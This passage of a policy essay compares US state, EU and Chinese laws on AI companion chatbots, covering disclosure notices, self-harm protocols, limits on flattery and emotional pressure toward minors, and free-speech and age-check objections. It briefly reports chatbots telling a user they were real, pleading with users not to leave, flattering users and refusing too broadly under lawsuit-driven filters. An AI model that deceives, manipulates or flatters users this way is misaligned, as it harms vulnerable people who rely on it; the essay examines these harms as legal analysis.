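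| What triggers disclosure | Any use | A reasonable person would take it for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Any use |
| What the notice must tell the user | They are not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| How often | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | No repeats for adults; every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors |
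| Who enforces it | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, who can claim at least $1,000 for each one | The attorney general and consumers, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

The California column describes the law as passed in 2025. In September 2026 the state amended the disclosure section through SB 1119 and the definitions section through its ban on AI toys.

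New York's definition has a gap that California's and Washington's do not. It lists three features joined by "and", so a system must have all three. A companion that remembered everything about its user and discussed his marriage every night would fall outside the law if it never asked about his feelings unprompted.

The New York and California laws also treat general assistants differently. New York excludes systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. California excludes a productivity bot only if people use it for nothing else. Someone who gives ChatGPT a persona and treats it as a partner is therefore probably using a companion chatbot under California law, but perhaps not under New York's.

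### What New York's notice must say

Two law firms have given operators different advice about what the New York notice must say. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, it must state that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions. *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* (2025), by another firm in the National Law Review, mentions only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

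The second reading is correct. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), as copied by Public.Law, requires a spoken or written notice "that the user is not communicating with a human". It does not mention emotion.

The other wording probably comes from a separate bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025). Its notice would have described the companion as a computer program and included, in large bold capitals, the sentence "It is unable to feel human emotion". The law New York enacted does not contain that sentence.

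The enacted notice corrects users who think they are talking to a person. The rejected one would also have told them that the companion's affection was not real, which is closer to what many of them need to hear. But it would have required every operator to make that claim, and some AI companies say they do not know whether it is true.

### When an operator has to disclose

Twelve states had companion bot laws in September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

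All twelve laws require disclosure, but California's does not require operators to tell adults that an app is a chatbot if that is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts this "reasonable person" standard with Washington's rule, which applies in all contexts.

A good argument for California's approach is that it avoids pointless notices by requiring them only where people would otherwise be misled. In the British persuasion study, nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so the label told them nothing new. But the law's "reasonable person" is roughly average, unlike the users most likely to be misled. California's text has no equivalent of the Federal Trade Commission's rule that a practice aimed at a vulnerable group should be judged by its effect on that group. It also leaves operators to decide initially whether their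 own products are misleading. Washington's rule is cruder, but it is clear when it applies.

States also disagree about reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorts eleven of the twelve states by how often they require them (Hawaii's governor had not yet signed its bill):

- Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users.
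- Connecticut and Washington do too, but require one every hour for minors.
- California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require reminders every three hours for minors only.

Seven of the eleven therefore require reminders for adults, which may do little and might distress some isolated users. Exempting adults avoids that risk, but then the requirement depends on the user's age. SB 243 treats a user as a minor only if the operator knows the user is one, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require operators to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

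### Washington's ban on claiming to be human

Washington has the strictest rules on what the companion itself says. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states ban companions from claiming to be human, but only when the user is a minor.

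Thongbue Wongbandue's death shows why these differences matter, although he lived in New Jersey, which is not one of the twelve states, and died before any of these laws took effect. Meta's chat already carried a line saying that AI generated the messages. If New York's 2025 law had applied, a prosecutor could have argued that the line was not "clear and conspicuous" because it scrolled out of view, and Meta might have had to move it. But neither that law nor SB 243 would have stopped the chatbot from telling him that it was real. Under Washington's law, that answer would itself have been evidence of a violation by Meta.

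Washington's law makes no exception for fiction. A chatbot may be able to play a vampire without claiming to be human, but that is harder with a detective who reminisces about his childhood in Chicago. An adult who knows the detective is software, and wants him to stay in character, cannot ask the operator to switch the rule off. The law may do only limited damage to storytelling, because it requires reasonable measures rather than perfect compliance. Still, an exception for adults who had asked for a story in advance would have protected people like Wongbandue almost as well.

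### Refusals the law requires

Washington's ban on claiming to be human is partly a rule about refusal, since a companion there must decline if its user asks it to say it is a person. The rules on self-harm require refusals more directly.

In California, an operator may not let a companion talk to users without a protocol "for preventing the production" of content about suicide or self-harm. Washington requires a protocol with reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. A companion in either state should therefore refuse a user who asks for a method of self-harm. New York's weaker 2025 law requires a referral to a crisis service and reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, but it does not expressly require the companion to withhold anything.

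These refusals are easy to justify because the harm is severe and permanent, and a person in a crisis may want something he would not want a week later. Deciding how the companion should refuse is harder. A companion that recited a hotline number and then ended the conversation might satisfy the referral duty while leaving a desperate person alone. Oregon's law comes closest to addressing this by requiring an "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral.

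The wording of California's law could also make companions refuse too much. A widow whose husband killed himself may want to talk about his death, and a protocol that blocks every mention of suicide would prevent that. The law does not require such a crude filter, but an operator worried about lawsuits might install one.

The rules on sexual content also differ by state. When a California operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop its companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Read literally, this leaves out much written erotic role-play, which was the Italian authority's concern about Replika. Washington's law covers "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue" with minors, so it includes text.

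Washington also prohibits certain techniques for prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor. A companion may not build a romantic bond with a minor, encourage secrets from parents, ask for purchases to keep the relationship going, or pretend to be lonely or distressed when the minor wants to leave. These rules would have covered the teenager who felt guilty for seeming to hurt a chatbot, but not an adult whose companion begs him to stay.

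Several states also forbid companions to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. That rule would cover some of the therapist characters on Character.AI. But a companion that claimed no qualifications and encouraged a user to stop taking medication would not break that rule or, in most cases, the rules on self-harm.

These provisions set out what a companion must refuse, but none of the three laws limits what else it may refuse. A care robot could still withhold Nina's tea until she said please. The laws also don't require operators to warn adult users before making their companion colder or removing a function they have paid for.

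### From California's veto to Adam's Law

It has been harder to settle how much to restrict companions for children. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm (ABC News, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, Newsom supported the aim but objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools".

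His objection has some force. Language models produce varied replies, and no company can guarantee that one will never fail, so a law that demands certainty may amount to a ban. Connecticut has nevertheless adopted a similar rule, which bars operators from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

California took a different approach in September 2026. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to look for dangers and show what they did about them, but doesn't ask for a guarantee. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law requires time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and safety plans. Companies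 must also assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm from a child, its operator must also alert the child's parents. This is probably right for most families, because a parent, unlike a chatbot, can stay with the child. But some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of their parents, and others may say nothing if they expect it to tell their parents. A companion should at least tell minors about the alerts at the outset, so that they do not learn about them only after triggering one.

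### New York's law on simulated feeling and flattery

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text is in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. They include outputs that:

- suggest that the AI is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
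- present something as its personal opinion or make an emotional appeal
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions without being asked
- encourage secrecy, isolation or self-harm
- describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, including general assistants. It exempts tools such as customer service bots that cannot discuss other subjects. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

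The new law forbids a companion to tell a 14-year-old that it misses her, which the 2025 law allows with a notice that the companion is not human. The new approach fits the evidence better, since teenagers have felt guilty about hurting chatbots they knew were artificial, and a label did not reliably undo the effects of a sycophantic chatbot. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), called the new law the strongest of its kind in the country.

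It also affects how a companion can refuse a minor in New York. "I'm not comfortable with that" suggests a feeling, and "I don't think you should" sounds like a personal opinion. It would be illegal for a chatbot to sob like the tower robot when talking to a 15-year-old. A companion will be safer giving a plain reason, such as that the request is dangerous or that the company does not allow it.

However, some of the list is too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An earlier draft, for example, covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text drops that condition, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). A tutor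 that praises a good essay ought to be safe, since true praise is not flattery in the usual sense, but an operator can't be sure the attorney general will agree.

The rule on memory may even be dangerous. It bars the AI from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This limits the false intimacy of a companion that remembers everything. But if a girl tells a companion on Monday that she has been cutting herself, then asks on Tuesday how to hide marks on her arms, the companion needs Monday's conversation to understand the question, and the law, read literally, forbids using it. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and an exception for safety would be a good first one.

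The law also prohibits features that deceive minors about the "non-sentient nature" of the AI. It therefore assumes that the AI is not sentient, while Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about that question. The assumption is probably sensible for children, because a child who wrongly believes that a chatbot suffers may let it control her life. But a company that believes nobody knows whether its chatbot has feelings would take a legal risk by letting the chatbot say so to a 17-year-old.

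### Whether the laws reach robots with bodies

Legislators wrote these laws about chatbots, but the definitions do not exclude companions with bodies. California's law covers "an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface" and defines artificial intelligence as something that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The state's ban on AI toys, in the text published by GovBuddy, refers to "any toy that includes a companion chatbot". This wording assumes that a physical object can contain one, which removes most of the remaining doubt about robots.

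California and Washington both exempt stand-alone devices that work as speakers and voice-activated assistants, a provision evidently written for smart speakers. The exemption applies only if the device neither sustains a relationship across several interactions nor produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A kitchen speaker that sets timers qualifies, but a companion robot is designed to do both of these things, and either would disqualify it.

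New York's law has no exemption for voice devices. The definitions in New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) depend on what the system does. A robot without a screen can comply because a spoken notice is enough.

None of the three laws covers a robot that doesn't converse. Paro has no language interface, so nobody has to tell a care home resident that it is a machine. But a sex robot that talks through a phone app may well count as a companion chatbot under California law, at least if it stores information about its owner from one conversation to the next.

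### One home robot under California's text

ElliQ, the tabletop robot for older people, is a useful test of SB 243:

1. Is it an AI system with a natural language interface? Yes, since people talk with it.
2. Can it meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship? Its maker advertises that it makes people less lonely, so it could hardly deny the first part. A robot that talks with the same person every day very probably meets the second.
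3. Does an exclusion apply? It is not a business tool or part of a video game. It is a device with a speaker and a voice interface, but if it sustains a relationship, it loses that exemption.
4. Would a reasonable person be misled into thinking it human? Almost certainly not, because anyone can see a machine on the table.

So ElliQ is probably a companion chatbot, but its maker need not tell an adult user that it isn't human, because its body makes that clear. The body doesn't show that a machine is choosing the words, however. A remote carer could be talking through it, as hidden people did in many robot experiments. If a robot's voice and replies were good enough to make a reasonable owner think a person was speaking through it, its maker would have to disclose that it isn't human.

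Other duties apply even when it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine. The maker must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish its details. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times it referred users to crisis services. For isolated older people who live with a robot, these duties may matter more than a notice that it is a machine. The maker must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, even when the user is an 80-year-old woman who lives alone. If the company knows that her ten-year-old grandson is talking to ElliQ, it must tell him that ElliQ is AI and remind him every three hours.

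In New York, ElliQ must give notice on every day its owner talks to it if it asks unprompted questions about her emotions and the other two features are present. Two owners of the same model could therefore hear different disclosures.

A robot meant for children may face the toy ban instead. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that a ban removes the incentive to compete on safety, because no product could be sold, however safe it was. That criticism is fair for a permanent ban, but less so for one that expires in 2031. The Office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, presents the ban as a pause in which the state can write proper safety rules, and makers who want to sell in 2031 have a reason to help write them.

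### Europe and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the start of the first interaction. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

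The exception for obvious cases resembles California's reasonable-person standard. ElliQ would probably fall under it too, and so might an app with "AI companion" in its name. But the Act's preamble says that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant to interact with them as well. This makes it harder for a company selling a robot for people with dementia to rely on what is obvious to a healthy adult. Article 50 does not require reminders every few hours. It applies to AI systems in general rather than to companions specifically, so it covers robots as well as software.

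China has written rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and must remind those who have used the service for more than two hours without a break. They must also offer an easy way to exit and may not obstruct users who want to leave.

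The Chinese rule requires providers to let users leave, and it protects adults as well as minors, whereas Washington forbids a companion to act hurt when a minor says goodbye. This duty deals with pleading companions directly, and much better than a notice that they are machines. The draft also told providers to take steps such as giving advance notice before they withdrew a feature, which Replika's users never got. However, the same rules restrict political content, which gives providers duties to the state that a democracy should not copy.

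### The free-speech objection to notices

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from censorship and from being forced to express a message. No court had struck down any of the twelve companion laws when Tobey and colleagues compared them, but a dispute over social media shows how a challenge might go.

On 13 November 2026, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York over a law that requires mental health warnings on social media. The group complains that the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group pointed to a similar measure in Colorado, which a court had already blocked.

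A companion notice is easier to defend. In a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Nobody disputes that a chatbot is not human, whereas people do argue about whether social media harms teenagers. New York's enacted notice fits the Court's test well, but the rejected sentence about emotion would not have, because it takes a position on a question that philosophers and some AI companies consider open.

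A requirement to repeat the notice is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A notice at the start of a conversation can prevent deception, but it is harder to show that a fourth one does so nine hours later, when the user has read the first three. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices required by California, partly because the state had not shown that one of the notices was needed. An operator could make the same argument about repeated reminders to adults. A state would have to answer that some people forget that they are talking to a machine during a long, emotional conversation, which is plausible but not well tested.

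### The free-speech objection to restricted outputs

Rules about what a companion may say raise a harder problem, because if its words are protected speech, New York is deciding which ideas and emotions a 17-year-old may encounter. The Supreme Court gave video games full protection as speech when it struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors. It held that a state has no free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed.

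A first reply is that a chatbot's output may not be speech, since no person chose the words. In May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output was protected. The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on it. But users have a right to receive information and stories, and that right need not depend on whether the author was human.

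Supporters can also argue that these laws regulate the design of a product. This argument is strongest for conduct such as obstructing someone who wants to leave or asking a child for money to continue a friendship. It is weaker for New York's second law, which defines most of its unsafe "features" by the outputs they generate. A ban on personal opinions, for example, looks very much like a rule about content.

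The provisions therefore deserve different answers. States have a strong case for stopping a companion from explaining how to commit suicide or having sexual conversations with a child. Washington's ban on claiming to be human is also defensible, because a company has no obvious right to lie to customers about what it is selling. However, an adult who chose to take part in a story isn't being deceived. The bans on flattery and opinions are the most likely to fail. If a court struck them down, the rest could survive, because the New York law provides for removing only the invalid part.

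### The age-check objection

Rules that protect minors can affect every adult, because operators have to work out who is a minor. New York's second law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but an operator may provide the listed features only if it has also used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. From January 2027, an adult who wants a companion that says "I love you" may therefore have to prove their age.

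Adults have good reasons to object to the check. Some have no suitable identity document, and others will not want their names linked to a record of their romantic or sexual conversations. A lonely man who refuses the check can still use a chatbot, but only one that cannot express affection or remember what he told it about his health last week.

The law requires operators to offer more than one way to check a user's age, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. They may accept a user's word that he is a minor, but not that he is an adult. These rules protect users if operators follow them, but a user has no practical way to confirm that a company has deleted his photograph.

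Courts have become more willing to accept age checks. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. A year later the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its law restricting minors' use of social media. In a Techdirt post, Mike Masnick criticises that ruling as the product of a moral panic and argues that age checks are spreading beyond the sexual content for which the Supreme Court approved them.

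The Texas ruling supports age checks for a companion's sexual content much better than for its friendly conversation. States may keep pornography from minors, so an age check there enforces a restriction that is already lawful, but the law does not similarly bar minors from hearing an opinion or a compliment. Ohio's case is closer to friendly conversation, but it concerned access to platforms where people talk to one another.

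A pending case could directly affect New York's companion law. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that NetChoice has challenged the state's SAFE for Kids Act under the First Amendment. The companion law borrows its methods for checking age from that act, which is Article 45 in New York State Senate's *General Business Law*. A victory for NetChoice would not automatically end the checks, because the companion law has its own rules for when those methods are not in force. But the next challenger might be able to use the court's reasoning.

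The more a state restricts, the more people have to prove their age. If New York prohibited only sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and pressure to stay, operators could drop most of these for everyone, and only adults who wanted sexual conversations would have to prove their age. Because the law also covers opinions, affection and memory, which many adults value, far more people will have to choose between proving their age and using a companion without these features.
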